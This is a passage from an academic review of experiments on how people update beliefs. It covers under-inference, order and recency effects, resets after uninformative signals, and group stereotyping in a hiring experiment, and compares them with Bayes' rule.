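In a 2014 working paper published in 2022, Möbius and colleagues gave participants an IQ test and asked how likely they were to have scored in the top half. Each person then saw four signals, each right 75% of the time, as in the hiring experiment. Benjamin reports that c was 0.27 for good news and 0.17 for bad news. Someone starting at 50% would rise to about 57% after a good signal and fall to about 45% after a bad one, whereas Bayes' rule gives 75% and 25%. People responded more to good news than to bad, but that difference was small compared with how far both responses fell short of Bayes' rule.

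The same participants also judged the performance of a robot, which had no bearing on their self-image. They under-inferred less about the robot and gave good and bad signals equal weight. This comparison suggests that self-image caused the difference, but the result depends on which participants are included. The researchers' preferred sample leaves out people who ever updated in the wrong direction or never updated in the right one. With everyone included, people responded more to positive signals than to negative ones about the robot as well.

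Other experiments conflict with this result and with one another. Eil and Rao (2011) found that people responded more to good news than to bad news about their beauty, but not about their intelligence. Coutts (2019) used a design much like that of Möbius and colleagues, with signals that were right 67% of the time, and found a stronger response to bad news. Among the economics experiments Benjamin reviews, three found a stronger response to good news, three found a stronger response to bad news in at least some conditions, and five found no difference. Neither the participants' starting beliefs nor the type of signal explains the disagreement.

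Psychologists using a different method have found more consistent results. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked people how likely they were to suffer misfortunes such as a car theft or Parkinson's disease, then told them how common each one was. People changed their estimates more when the news was better than they had expected. But the good news went to people who had started out pessimistic, who could have differed from those who got bad news in other ways, such as how sure they were. Kuzmanovic and colleagues (2015) addressed this by making up the figures at random and still found a stronger response to good news.

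These studies concern how common a misfortune is, while the economists' experiments mostly use abstract signals about ability, so both findings could be right. Neither finding gives much reason to expect an imbalance in the hiring experiment, where the evaluator judges a stranger. The card experiments are a closer match, and in those the color of the deck and the suit of the card made no detectable difference to how far people's beliefs moved.

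### Objections to the method

Critics have long suspected that the experiments themselves produce under-inference, also called conservatism. Lejarraga and Hertwig quote a 1977 report in which the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel dismissed it as "a fluke of the paradigm". Participants could misread the instructions, distrust the signals, avoid the ends of the slider or answer carelessly, and any of these might make their beliefs seem to move too little.

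The data suggest that most participants understood the task. Augenblick and colleagues included a few uninformative cards, drawn from decks with identical contents, and 96% of the people who saw them answered exactly 50%. Nearly everyone moved in the right direction after an informative card, and average answers rose steadily with the strength of the signal. Practice did help, since both over-inference and under-inference were larger in the early rounds.

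People who don't respond at all are a bigger concern in some studies. Benjamin describes several in which a third to a half of participants left their belief unchanged after a signal. Coutts attributed the under-inference in one experiment to these cases, but other researchers still found under-inference after excluding them. In the hiring experiment, evaluators moved the slider in the right direction after 92% of signals, so unchanged answers can't have lowered the average update by much.

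Distrust is harder to rule out, since it produces the same slider answers as under-inference. Three kinds of evidence suggest that it is not the main cause. In many early experiments, researchers drew the chips in front of participants, which gave them less reason to be suspicious. In others, participants estimated for themselves how likely each signal was, such as how likely a reconnaissance report would be if war were coming. They still updated less than their own estimates implied, although Benjamin cautions that they may have been unsure of those estimates or thought the reports overlapped. Finally, a general distrust of signals should make people under-infer from weak signals too, but people over-infer from those.

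#### Caution about extreme answers

Someone may believe that a claim is 95% likely but hesitate to give an answer that high. DuCharme (1970) found that, even after a single signal, people's answers matched Bayes' rule almost exactly when the correct probability was between about 27% and 73%, and were not extreme enough only outside that range. Participants reported odds, which have no upper limit, so the end of the scale did not limit their answers. Phillips and Edwards had earlier found that people gave less extreme answers as probabilities than as odds, so the format of the question also matters.

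Caution about extreme answers isn't the whole explanation, because Benjamin shows that people respond differently to problems with the same correct answer. In an experiment by Griffin and Tversky (1992), samples of different sizes pointed to the same probability of 77%, and people gave less extreme answers for the larger samples. Caution also can't explain why people update too much after a weak signal, when the correct answer is close to 50%.

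Reluctance to give extreme answers may still contribute to the shortfall in the hiring experiment. If an evaluator's estimate for a candidate starts at 60%, a positive signal should raise it to 82%, which is outside DuCharme's range, and a negative signal should lower it to 33%, which is inside. Evaluators who were only avoiding extreme answers would therefore update too little after the positive signal but not after the negative one.

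Feedback can change how people use the response scale without improving their reasoning. Donnell and DuCharme (1975) told participants the correct probability after each of 60 problems, and under-inference disappeared, mostly within the first ten problems. When the researchers switched to a kind of problem that untrained people usually get right, the trained participants over-inferred, apparently because they had learned to give more extreme answers.

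#### Noisy answers and cognitive uncertainty

Random error can also look like a bias. Lejarraga and Hertwig note that it pulls average judgments toward the middle, which can resemble either conservatism or base-rate neglect, depending on the problem. Suppose people who see a 75% signal answer correctly seven times in eight and otherwise pick a number from 0 to 100 at random. Their average answer is about 72%, which looks like a c of about 0.85, although nobody consistently misjudges the signal.

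The same carelessness would pull the average answer to a 55% signal down toward 50%, so it can't explain over-inference. Carelessness could produce over-inference if people always knew which way the signal pointed and their careless answers were spread evenly between 50% and 100%. On average, they would then go too far after weak signals and not far enough after strong ones. But the crossover would be at 75%, higher than the 64% and 68% in the card experiments.

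Enke and Graeber (2023) treat this kind of imprecision as part of how people think. They propose that people have *cognitive uncertainty*, meaning they know they may not have worked out the right answer. People therefore stay closer to their starting belief, and those who feel less sure respond less to the evidence. On this account, under-inference is a cautious response to a hard calculation and should occur with signals of every strength. Augenblick and colleagues point out that Enke and Graeber did not test very weak signals, and argue that people who are sure which way a signal points fall back on the strength of a typical signal rather than on their starting belief.

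People in the second card experiment reported how certain they were that the best answer was within one percentage point of their own, a measure taken from Enke and Graeber. Those who were less certain distinguished less between weak and strong signals, as the model predicts, but the estimate was imprecise and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Other measures gave clearer results, with a larger bias among people who scored lower on a short reasoning test and among those whose responses varied more from question to question. Careless answering would also produce the second of these results.

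## Repeated, mixed and contradictory signals

An evaluator who infers too little from every signal, always to the same degree, will end up less certain than Bayes' rule requires, but will reach the same judgment whether a good reference comes before or after a bad one. Many people instead react more strongly to a signal when it comes last or breaks a run, which experiments with a single signal can't reveal.

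### Two properties of Bayesian updating

The odds formula implies that Bayesian updating is *order independent*, meaning that the same signals lead to the same posterior in any order. One positive and one negative signal should leave a 60% candidate at 60%, whichever came first.

The order of the signals can change people's final belief even if they apply the same rule to every signal. Suppose an evaluator reads each signal correctly but gives the prior only half its proper weight (c = 1 and d = 0.5 in Grether's equation). For the candidate with a 60% prior, a positive signal raises the belief to 79%, and a negative one then lowers it to 39%. If the negative signal comes first, the belief falls to 29% and then rises to 66%. The evaluator therefore rejects a candidate whose positive signal came first and passes one with the same evidence in the opposite order.

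The second property is *prior sufficiency*, which means that the latest posterior contains all the information the evaluator needs from earlier signals. Suppose one candidate comes from a group in which 60% are qualified, and a positive signal raises their probability of being qualified to 82%. Another candidate has had no signals but comes from a group in which 82% are qualified. A negative signal should now lower the probability to 60% for both. An evaluator who responds differently to the two candidates is using something besides the current probability.

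An updating rule can have one property without the other. The evaluator who gives the prior half its weight satisfies prior sufficiency, because each new belief depends only on the last belief and the new signal. Someone who recounts all the pluses and minuses each time isn't affected by their order, but may give a different answer for five pluses and three minuses than for two pluses and no minuses, even though the evidence is equally strong. An evaluator who under-infers equally from every signal satisfies both properties, so satisfying both doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs.

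### Testing both properties in the same people

Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, tested both properties with 240 people recruited on Prolific. A spinning wheel picked one of two ten-card decks, one mostly blue and the other mostly orange. Participants saw four cards drawn from that deck one at a time, each returned before the next draw. After every card, they reported how likely each deck was to be the one picked. They could still see the earlier cards on the screen, but not their earlier answers.

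Sarnoff split participants into four groups of 60. A card's color indicated the right deck 60% of the time in two groups and 80% in the other two. At each accuracy level, the wheel gave the decks equal chances in one group and favored one deck in the other. Sarnoff made sure each person saw several sequences with three cards of one color and one of the other, with the odd card in different positions.

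In the group with even chances and 60% accuracy, people's average answers were close to correct. After two blue cards and one orange, the mostly blue deck was 60% likely, and the average answer was 58%. After three blue cards and one orange, the correct answer and the average answer were both 69%.

People's belief in the deck that the evidence favored also depended on when the odd card came. When it came last rather than earlier, belief was about 9 points lower after three cards and about 10 points lower after four. Belief differed by a point or less among the earlier positions. Most of the effect came from a minority of people. A statistical procedure that sorts people by their answers put 14 of the 47 people analyzed in this group (30%) into a cluster whose belief was 38 points lower when the odd card came last. The other 33 showed no reliable order effect. With the more accurate cards,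 11 of 48 people (23%) were in the equivalent cluster.

When an orange card followed two or three blue ones, people in the minority often reported that the mostly orange deck was more likely, as if they had seen only the last card. If they then saw another blue card after two blues and an orange, their answer was about right again. Sarnoff excluded people who made mistakes in at least half of their decisions, and one of the listed mistakes was giving the signal's accuracy as the answer when it was not correct. This may have removed some people who consistently judged by the last card alone, so the minority could be larger in an unfiltered sample.

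To test prior sufficiency, Sarnoff then gave the same people problems that each stated a starting probability, between 50% and 95%, and added a single card. Sarnoff could compare how a person updated from, say, 70% when they had reached that figure themselves and when the experimenter had supplied it. If prior sufficiency holds, the two answers should match, even if both are wrong.

People's answers in a sequence generally differed from their answers to the matching one-card problem. After three blue cards and one orange, with a blue card last, their answers were 7 points higher in the sequence, and 14 points higher with the more accurate cards. The majority responded more to cards that agreed with the earlier evidence, and less to cards that contradicted it, than they did in the one-card problems. When the last card contradicted the earlier ones, the minority responded to it more strongly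 than in the one-card problem. Their answers were 19 points lower in the sequence with the less accurate cards, so their overreaction depended on having watched the run of matching cards build up.

Comparisons between groups gave a similar result. Someone who starts at 50% and sees a blue card that is right 60% of the time has the same information as someone who starts at 60%. Sarnoff compared people who had correctly reported 60% after their first card with people who had been given 60% as a prior. After the same three further cards, those who had seen the first card were 4 to 9 points more confident.

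Most participants seem to have kept track of all the cards. When the colors were balanced, nearly everyone returned to 50%. But participants were about 7 points more confident after three blue cards and one orange than after two blue cards, although the correct answer is 69% in both cases. They apparently treated more cards as stronger evidence, even when the extra cards canceled out. They can't simply have been reporting the share of blue cards, because that share is lower in the longer sequence.

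This matters for the weights c and d in the previous section. When researchers apply Grether's equation to a sequence, they assume prior sufficiency, because the equation contains only the last belief and the new signal. Sarnoff found that the equation fitted the answers poorly, even when the weights could vary from person to person. Benjamin's average c of 0.53 comes from experiments in which people updated after each new signal, so it may reflect both a weak response to the new signal and a habit of going back over the old ones.

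### A prior, two signals together, or one at a time

Agranov and Reshidi (2024), in *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating*, gave people the same information in different forms. Their 1,202 participants, also from Prolific, judged whether a project was a success or a failure. In the main comparison, a source that was right 85% of the time pointed to failure, and one that was right 80% of the time pointed to success. The correct probability of success is 41%. In a harder version, the sources were right 95% and 85% of the time, and the correct probability is 23%.

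Some participants received the more accurate source as a prior ("85% of projects fail") and the less accurate one as a signal. The rest started from 50% and received two signals, either together or one after the other. About 100 people took part in each version, and each played 20 rounds and received feedback after every round. The table shows the average probability of success they reported.

| Form of the information | 85% source against 80% source | 95% source against 85% source |
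|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41% | 23% |
| Prior, then signal | 64% | 62% |
| Two signals together | 42% | 33% |
| More accurate signal first | 61% | 64% |
| More accurate signal last | 32% | 25% |

Timing made the largest difference. When the signals came one at a time, people gave too much weight to the second, and many answered as if only that one counted. Reversing the order moved their answers by 29 points in the easier problem and 39 in the harder one. The first signal was still on the screen, and most people had just interpreted it correctly, so they had neither forgotten nor misunderstood it. The design may have encouraged people to overweight the second signal, because they answered for both of its possible values at once, which draws attention to it.

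In Agranov and Reshidi's study, the average answer was about the same whether the first of two pieces of information came as a prior or as a signal, though there were fewer extreme answers when both came as signals. The similar averages seem to conflict with Sarnoff's comparison between groups, in which a first card had a more lasting effect than an equivalent prior. But the gap in Sarnoff's study tended to grow as more cards arrived, and Agranov and Reshidi added only one signal after the first piece of information.

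Agranov and Reshidi's comparison also offers an explanation for base-rate neglect. The problem with an 85% prior and an 80% signal is a classic demonstration, in which people typically answer well above the Bayesian 41%. They attribute 86% of that error to timing in the easier problem and 78% in the harder one. On this account, people underweight the prior largely because it comes first, and they would underweight any other information that came first.

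#### Weighing two signals of different accuracy

When the two signals arrived together, people answered the easier problem almost perfectly but were 10 points too high in the harder one. The second is harder because the same five-point gap in accuracy makes a bigger difference to the odds when both sources are more accurate. In the easier problem, a source that is right 85% of the time multiplies the odds by 5.7 and one that is right 80% of the time by 4, so the first is about 1.4 times as strong. In the harder problem, the sources are right 97% and 92% of the time and multiply the odds by 32 and 11.5, so the first is 2.8 times as strong. If the sources disagree, the less accurate one's claim is 41% likely to be true in the easier problem and 26% in the harder one.

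Someone who looked only at the gap in accuracy would take five points off 50% and answer 45% both times. Agranov and Reshidi tested six pairs of signals with 599 people and found that answers fell about midway between this subtraction and Bayes' rule. The errors were larger when the signals were more accurate and when their accuracies differed more. The evaluators in the hiring experiment didn't face this difficulty, because all their signals were equally accurate, so a plus and a minus cancelled without any arithmetic.

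In the harder problem, people came closest to the correct answer when the more accurate signal arrived last. They gave too little weight to its accuracy and too much to its recency, and the two errors happened to offset each other. An organization could use this by showing a manager the best evidence last, but it would need to know how large both errors were. It wouldn't need to know this if it showed the manager all the evidence together.

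### Going back to the evidence

People who don't trust their current estimate may want to see the original signals again. In *Do Individuals Treat Their Posterior Beliefs as Sufficient Statistics?*, Kang, Agranov and colleagues (2026) had 860 people each judge 20 problems in which a computer drew between one and 15 balls from one of two bags. Participants then tried answering follow-up questions both with only their own earlier estimate and with only the original prior and signals. Finally, they chose which of the two they wanted to see for later questions.

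Among the 427 people who expected a new signal with each later question, 68% chose to see the original signals rather than their own estimate. Some were close to indifferent, but 30% of the group would have turned down a 5-cent bonus to keep the signals, while 13% would have turned it down to keep their estimate. In the other group, people expected no new signal and only had to answer the same question again, yet 60% still preferred the signals.

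When the researchers offered the correct probability as a third option, 76% of those who had chosen the signals in the first group took it instead, so they did not object to summaries in general. People mainly doubted their own summary. When they had felt unsure about a question, 72% wanted the signals back, compared with 56% when they had felt confident. The number of balls they would have to review made no significant difference.

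Participants chose the format in which they had felt more confident. In the trial questions, about half of them had been closer to Bayes' rule with the signals and half with their own estimate, but this did not predict which format they chose. A manager who rereads every reference before deciding may therefore feel surer without judging any better.

### When signals agree, and when one breaks the run

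The hiring experiment roughly measures how far consistent signals move people. Coffman and colleagues estimate that evaluators' belief in a 40% candidate was about 47 percentage points lower when all signals were negative than when all were positive. Under Bayes' rule, the gap would be 48 points after one signal and 99 points after five.

The estimate of 47 points comes from a regression that pools evaluations based on one to five signals. A gap of that size would mean nearly perfect updating after one signal but severe under-inference after five. Because the Bayesian gap is already 79 points after two signals, the estimate suggests that evaluators updated too little overall, but it can't show by how much.

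*Can Agents Add and Subtract When Forming Beliefs?* (Kieren, Müller-Dethard and Weber, 2021) examined how people's beliefs change when a run of agreeing signals ends. Participants judged whether an imaginary asset was good (its price rose 70% of the time) or bad (its price fell 70% of the time). They saw six price changes, exactly one of which went against the others, and reported a probability after each change. The researchers recruited 2,061 people for four experiments and analyzed 1,482, excluding those whose beliefs were more than 50 points from the correct answer.

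After three rises, the asset is 93% likely to be good. A fall should bring the probability back to 84%, where it stood after two rises. Because the fall should undo the last rise, comparing the two changes tests how people update even if their probabilities are wrong. In the first experiment, the last rise in a run added 3 points to the average belief that the asset was good, and the fall that followed removed 14. Under Bayes' rule, each change should have been about 8 points. When a run of falls ended with a rise, the last fall removed 6 points and the rise added 14.

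People therefore reacted too little to the run and too much to the signal that broke it. Caution about extreme answers can't explain the difference, because someone who always shrinks their answer toward 50% by the same rule would still return to their earlier answer when two signals cancel each other out.

The overreaction was brief. When a fall interrupted a run of rises and another rise followed, the fall lowered belief by about 16 points on average, and the next rise restored 12 of those points. The strong reaction also occurred only after at least two agreeing signals in a row. When the signals alternated from the start, people reacted about correctly or even too little.

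Kieren and colleagues attribute the pattern to attention. In another of their experiments, people spent less time on each new signal as a run grew longer, then slowed down when a signal broke the run, especially a long one. They may have decided their belief was good enough until something suggested otherwise. The pattern also appeared when participants knew the coming price changes in advance, so a belief that the price was due to turn can't explain it.

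Similarly, in data on more than 1,400 American companies from 2009 to 2020, share prices reacted more to an earnings surprise when it went in the opposite direction from the previous one. This is weaker evidence of a mistake, because a real company can change, whereas the quality of the imaginary asset was fixed. A bad quarter after several good ones may mean that the business has deteriorated.

#### Resistance to contrary signals

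Older experiments found the opposite reaction. In *Sequential Effects in the Revision of Subjective Probabilities* (1967), Pitz, Downing and Reinhold reported that people lowered their confidence less after a contrary signal than they had raised it after a supporting one. The psychologists called this the *inertia effect*. If an evaluator starts with an estimate of 60% for a candidate and sees a positive signal and then a negative one, inertia would leave the estimate above 60%, while overreaction to the negative signal would leave it below.

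Sarnoff's results suggest that resistance and overreaction can occur in the same experiment. Compared with their own answers to one-card problems, most participants responded less to a contrary card when it came in a sequence, and a minority responded much more. A sample's average could therefore show either reaction, depending on how many people of each kind it contains. That would help explain why published results conflict, although nobody has shown that it accounts for the difference between these studies.

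### Primacy, recency and the form of the task

Psychologists call it *primacy* when early evidence has too much influence and *recency* when late evidence does. *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (Hogarth and Einhorn, 1992) reviews experiments on both and proposes a model that relates the two effects to the form of the task.

In their model, people adjust their current belief with each new piece of evidence. Negative evidence removes a share of the current belief, so it has more effect on a strong belief. Positive evidence closes a share of the remaining distance to certainty, so it has more effect on a weak one. If both shares are 30%, a positive piece raises a belief of 60% to 72%, and a negative piece then lowers it to 50%. In the other order, the belief falls to 42% and then rises to 59%. Each piece has more effect when it comes second, because negative evidence then acts on a stronger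 belief and positive evidence on a weaker one.

In the model, recency, the excess influence of later evidence, occurs when people revise their belief after every piece. People who answer only once, at the end of a short, simple series, instead form a first impression and adjust it once for everything else. This gives the first impression too much influence, an effect called primacy. If the evidence is complicated, people have to work through it piece by piece even when they answer only once, so recency returns. In a long series, people respond less and less to new evidence, which favors primacy.

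In *Information Partitioning, Learning, and Beliefs* (Kieren, Mertes and Weber, 2024), participants used a chart of 50 price changes to estimate how often the price tended to rise. One group saw the whole chart at once and answered once, while the other watched it build up and answered after every ten changes. Both groups ended with the same information, but the second group's errors were 28% larger, and its members gave more weight to the latest changes. These differences could come from seeing the evidence in pieces, from answering repeatedly, or from both.

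In a second experiment, people who had followed the chart in stages watched it being redrawn from the beginning and had to pick out the price at five moments before giving their final answer. This nearly removed the gap between the groups. Reviewing evidence can therefore help when the review makes people look at all of it, although in Kang and colleagues' experiment, the people who wanted their old signals back did not generally benefit.

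The table brings together the features of a task that seem to matter.

| Feature of the task | Typical effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One piece at a time, with an answer after each | Recency | Hogarth and Einhorn; Agranov and Reshidi |
| Short, simple evidence, with one answer at the end | Primacy | Hogarth and Einhorn |
| Complicated evidence, with one answer at the end | Recency | Hogarth and Einhorn |
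| A long series | Weaker response to later evidence | Hogarth and Einhorn |
| Two signals of similar accuracy shown together | Nearly correct weights | Agranov and Reshidi |
| Two or more agreeing signals, then a contrary one | Overreaction, mostly undone by the next signal | Kieren, Müller-Dethard and Weber |
| Signals that alternate from the start | About the right response, or slightly too weak | Kieren, Müller-Dethard and Weber |

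Evaluators in the hiring experiment set the slider again after each signal, so recency is the most likely order effect there. The signals are equally accurate, which should limit the effect, because anyone who counts the pluses and minuses can see when they cancel out.

### When an early favorite changes how people read the evidence

A reference letter is much more open to interpretation than a plus or a minus. A manager who already favors a candidate may read "works independently" as a strength, while one who favors somebody else may read it as a sign of trouble with colleagues. Psychologists call this *information distortion*, the tendency to evaluate new evidence as more favorable to whichever option is currently ahead.

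To measure how an early favorite distorts people's reading of evidence, researchers ask one group to rate each piece of evidence on its own, so that no favorite emerges. A second group receives the pieces in sequence, rates each one and says which option is leading. If the second group's ratings favor the leading option more than the first group's do, the lead has changed how they read the evidence. In *Biased Interpretation of Evidence by Mock Jurors*, Carlson and Russo (2001) found this effect in both students and people waiting for jury duty. The prospective jurors distorted the evidence about twice as much as the students.

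The distortion can reverse a choice. In *Choosing an Inferior Alternative* (2006), Russo, Carlson and Meloy first showed each participant the information that most favored the option that participant liked less. This gave the option an early lead. Participants then interpreted the later information in its favor, and a majority ended up choosing it.

In this form of primacy, the first piece of evidence changes what people think the later pieces mean. In Hogarth and Einhorn's model, people instead give the first piece too much weight when they combine the evidence. A panel can guard against this shift in meaning by having members rate each answer or reference separately, before anyone says which candidate is ahead.

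Interpreting new evidence in light of earlier evidence can be reasonable. If four referees praise a candidate and a fifth, whom the manager doesn't know, harshly criticizes the candidate, the manager has some reason to doubt the fifth referee's judgment. This is consistent with Bayes' rule when a source's reliability is uncertain. The hiring experiment removed that uncertainty by telling evaluators that every signal was right 75% of the time.

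### Signals that carry no information

Evidence that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should leave the odds unchanged. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) tested 379 people in a laboratory at the University of Siena to see whether it does.

One group read a story about thefts in a small town with two suspects. In each of ten rounds, they received a clue and reported how likely each suspect was to be guilty. Each clue had a 45% chance of naming the real thief, a 30% chance of naming the other suspect, and a 25% chance of describing the investigation without mentioning either. Participants knew that clues of this last kind were equally likely whoever was guilty. A second group had the same problem with colored balls drawn from an urn, where white balls were uninformative. A third group read the story with the same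 informative clues, but in place of each uninformative clue they received a message that there was no new information.

| Version | How often people changed their belief after an uninformative signal | Average change, counting no change as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Story with irrelevant clues | 76% | 14 points |
| Urn with white balls | 64% | 10 points |
| Story with "no information" messages | 62% | 5 points |

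The last row shows that people often adjust their answer simply because someone asks for it again, but those adjustments were small. The irrelevant clues led to much larger adjustments, although they added no information to the messages.

Many of the larger changes were *resets*, in which people who had favored one suspect went to exactly 50%. Each informative clue multiplies the odds by 0.45/0.30, or 1.5, so someone who has seen three more clues against one suspect than the other should be at 77%, but a reset discards that evidence. Albertazzi and colleagues classified participants by the updating rule that best matched their answers. A rule with resets was the best match for 37% of participants in the story with irrelevant clues, 22% in the urn version and 9% in the story with "no information" messages.

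A reset could be momentary, with the person privately keeping their earlier belief. To check, the researchers looked at what people reported when the next clue was informative. In the story with irrelevant clues, these answers were 19 points from the Bayesian answer for someone starting from the earlier belief, but only about 4 points, on average, from the answer for someone starting at 50%. The urn version gave a similar result, so most people seem to have continued from the reset.

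The comparison between the two stories is the most convincing part of the experiment because the stories differed only in their uninformative messages. The evidence that a story causes more resets than an urn is weaker. Resets were somewhat more common in the story at each level of accumulated evidence, but those differences could have been due to chance.

Albertazzi and colleagues relate their findings to the *dilution effect*, in which irrelevant details weaken the influence of relevant ones. Earlier experiments with urns had conflicting results. Troutman and Shanteau (1977) found that uninformative samples moved judgments toward 50%, while LaBella and Koehler (2004) found that people who updated step by step mostly ignored such samples. In an experiment by Kieren and Weber, uninformative signals moved beliefs up or down depending on whether they looked like good or bad news. The irrelevant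 clues in the theft story favored neither suspect, which may be why people's judgments moved toward the middle.

Resets resemble the strong reactions to a last signal in the card and project experiments. Someone who judges by the latest signal alone will say 80% after a signal that is right 80% of the time, whatever came before, and 50% after one that carries no information. This would explain why some people can interpret every signal correctly and still lose track of what the signals add up to. It would also mean that anyone who keeps gathering evidence until they feel sure has to gather more of it. In simulations based on the resets they observed, Albertazzi and colleagues found that people needed substantially more signals to reach a firm belief.

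## How the starting belief shapes later updates

People who reset to 50% after an irrelevant clue lose their starting belief altogether, but evaluators in the hiring experiment generally kept much of theirs. If one evaluator's initial assessment was 10 points higher than another's, the gap was still about 4 to 7 points on average after both had seen the same two signals. Under Bayes' rule, a starting belief also affects later beliefs, but how much of it should remain depends on the signals.

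### Where evaluators started

On average, evaluators gave candidates with a 60% prior a 60% chance of being qualified, and candidates with a 40% prior a 47% chance. Individual answers varied widely, and only about one in six matched the prior exactly. Coffman and colleagues suggest that the spread could reflect careless answers, guesses based on the preferences in the profile, a liking for candidates similar to oneself, or bias related to gender or group comparisons.

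Careless answers pull averages toward the middle of the scale, which could explain why the 40% candidates were rated too highly. But they should also have pulled the other group's average below 60%, so evaluators seem to have been slightly generous as well. Their average assessment across all candidates was 54%, although only half of the candidates in the four pools were qualified.

Evaluators' initial assessments of a candidate also depended on the other group in the pool. Each point of advantage that the candidate's group had over the other group raised the initial assessment by 0.16 points, so a 20-point advantage raised it by about 3 points. The effect was larger for women (0.19) than for men (0.12), which means women gained more when their group was stronger and lost more when it was weaker. The effect hardly changed when the economists left out each evaluator's first candidate, so unfamiliarity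 with the task doesn't explain it.

Coffman and colleagues attribute the effect to stereotyping, as modeled by Bordalo, Coffman and others (2016). In the model, people overestimate how common a trait is in a group if it is more common there than in a comparison group. Benjamin gives the example of Florida, where people overestimate the share of residents aged 65 or over because that share is higher than in the United States as a whole.

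The model has a simple form when there are only two possibilities. In the 60-40 pool, qualified candidates are 1.5 times as common among the men as among the women, and unqualified candidates are two-thirds as common. The perceived odds that a man is qualified are then

1.5 × (1.5 / 0.67)^ρ

where ρ measures how strongly the comparison affects beliefs. If ρ is zero, the evaluator says 60%. If it is 0.16, the evaluator says 63%, about what the experiment found, and the same value lowers a woman in that pool from 40% to 37%. In the 60-60 pool both ratios equal 1, so the comparison has no effect whatever the value of ρ.

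### How much of the starting belief survives

Coffman and colleagues measured how closely later beliefs followed the initial assessment. They used only evaluators who had to view every signal, because letting people stop early would affect which beliefs remain in the data. The table shows how much higher the later belief was for each extra point in the initial assessment.

The Bayesian figures are new calculations for someone who starts exactly at the prior. If p is the starting belief and L is the combined likelihood ratio of the signals, the posterior is Lp / (Lp + 1 − p), and each extra point of starting belief adds L / (Lp + 1 − p)² points to the posterior. For a candidate with a 60% prior and one negative signal, each extra point adds 0.333 / 0.6², or 0.93 points.

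| Signals seen | 40% prior, evaluators | 40% prior, Bayesian | 60% prior, evaluators | 60% prior, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| One negative | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Two positives | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| One positive, one negative | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Two negatives | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

The amount of their starting belief that evaluators carried forward varied much less with the signals than it would under Bayes' rule. Starting beliefs should matter least when two signals both confirm them, because every Bayesian is then close to certain. In those cases, evaluators carried forward about twice as much of their starting belief as a Bayesian would. When the signals disagreed with each other, evaluators carried forward too little.

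The row for mixed signals is the easiest to interpret because the two signals cancel. Evaluators who started 20 points apart should have stayed 20 points apart, but they ended up only 13 or 14 points apart.

Base-rate neglect could produce this. At each update, the prior is the belief the person held just before the new signal, and a person with base-rate neglect gives it too little weight. After two signals, the starting belief has been underweighted twice. If the weight is about 0.8 each time, the starting belief ends up with a weight of about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, close to what the experiment found.

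Slider errors could also produce this pattern. If an evaluator who believes 60% accidentally leaves the slider at 70%, and later updates from 60%, the first answer will seem to have faded. In a regression, such errors shrink the measured link between initial and later assessments in proportion to their share of the variation in initial assessments. They would have to account for about a third of that variation to reduce the coefficient from 1.00 to the observed figures. That seems possible, given how many evaluators gave answers other than the prior.

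The other rows are harder to judge because the Bayesian relationship between starting and updated belief is a curve. After two positive signals, an extra point of starting belief adds 0.27 points to the Bayesian answer when the starting belief is 60%, but 2.8 points when it is 10%. Coffman and colleagues fitted a straight line through evaluators with many different starting beliefs. If those beliefs had been spread evenly from 0 to 100%, perfect Bayesian answers would have given a slope of 0.63 after two agreeing signals. The evaluators' beliefs were probably less spread out, so their slopes of 0.44 to 0.54 may not be far from Bayesian. The curve cannot explain the result for mixed signals, where the Bayesian relationship is a straight line.

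### The other group affects updating too

The comparison between groups influenced evaluators again when the signals arrived. The next table compares candidates with the same prior and the same signals but from different pools. It shows how many points higher or lower evaluators' beliefs were in an unequal pool than in an equal one, holding the initial assessment constant. Asterisks mark differences statistically significant at the 5% level.

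| Signals seen | 40% candidate, other group stronger | 60% candidate, other group weaker |
|---|---|---|
| One positive | −2.2* | −0.1 |
| One negative | 0.0 | +1.9* |
| Two positives | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| One positive, one negative | −0.6 | +1.5* |
| Two negatives | +0.8 | +3.5* |

A 40% candidate benefited less from a good signal when the other group was stronger, and a 60% candidate suffered less from bad signals when the other group was weaker. When the signals confirmed the prior, the other group's strength made no significant difference.

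These effects add to the bias in the starting belief. Before any signals, evaluators rated a 60% candidate 3.2 points higher if the other group was weaker. For a Bayesian who started with that gap, two negative signals would shrink it to about 1.6 points. The evaluators kept about 1.4 points of the original gap and added 3.5, for a total of nearly 5. In this case, the evidence increased the influence of an irrelevant comparison when it should have reduced it.

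Across all five signals, the pattern for 60% candidates was similar. Coffman and colleagues estimate that belonging to the stronger group added about 3 points if every signal so far had been negative, and nothing if every signal had been positive. The estimates for 40% candidates were in the same direction, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.107).

#### Could the difference be rational?

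Evaluators with different starting beliefs should update by different amounts after the same signal. So someone whose only mistake was a biased initial assessment might also seem to update in a biased way. The regression controls for the initial assessment, but it assumes the effect is linear.

Coffman and colleagues calculated the answer Bayes' rule would give after each signal, starting from the evaluator's own previous slider answer, even if that answer was mistaken. They then tested whether relative advantage still helped predict the evaluator's actual answer. If group comparisons had affected only the starting belief, they should have had no further effect.

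With this adjustment, a 40% candidate still gained about 2.6 points less from a positive signal when the other group was stronger. A 60% candidate from the stronger group kept about 2 points more after one negative signal and 2.5 more after two. The effect was again not significant for confirming signals.

The adjustment corrects for the curve but not for noise, because it uses the same slider answers. Suppose the comparison truly raises an evaluator's starting belief by 3.2 points. After a negative signal about a 60% candidate, a Bayesian should keep 93% of that increase, or 3 points. The first regression attributes only 0.67 × 3.2, or 2.1 points, to the initial assessment. If noise caused that low figure, the remaining 0.8 points will look like an effect of the other group on updating, even if the evaluator updated correctly.

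That is a little under half of the 1.9 points observed. The same reasoning explains about half a point of the 2.2 points for a 40% candidate with a positive signal. It predicts almost no effect after confirming signals, so noise alone could produce a weaker version of the whole pattern. It explains very little of the 3.5 points after two negative signals, so that result is the strongest evidence that the other group affects the updating itself.

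When the economists added the evaluators who chose their own signals, one result went the other way. The 40% candidates with two negative signals did slightly better, by 1.7 points, if the other group was stronger. This comparison is less reliable than the one in the table because those evaluators decided when to stop.

### Reading evidence through the group

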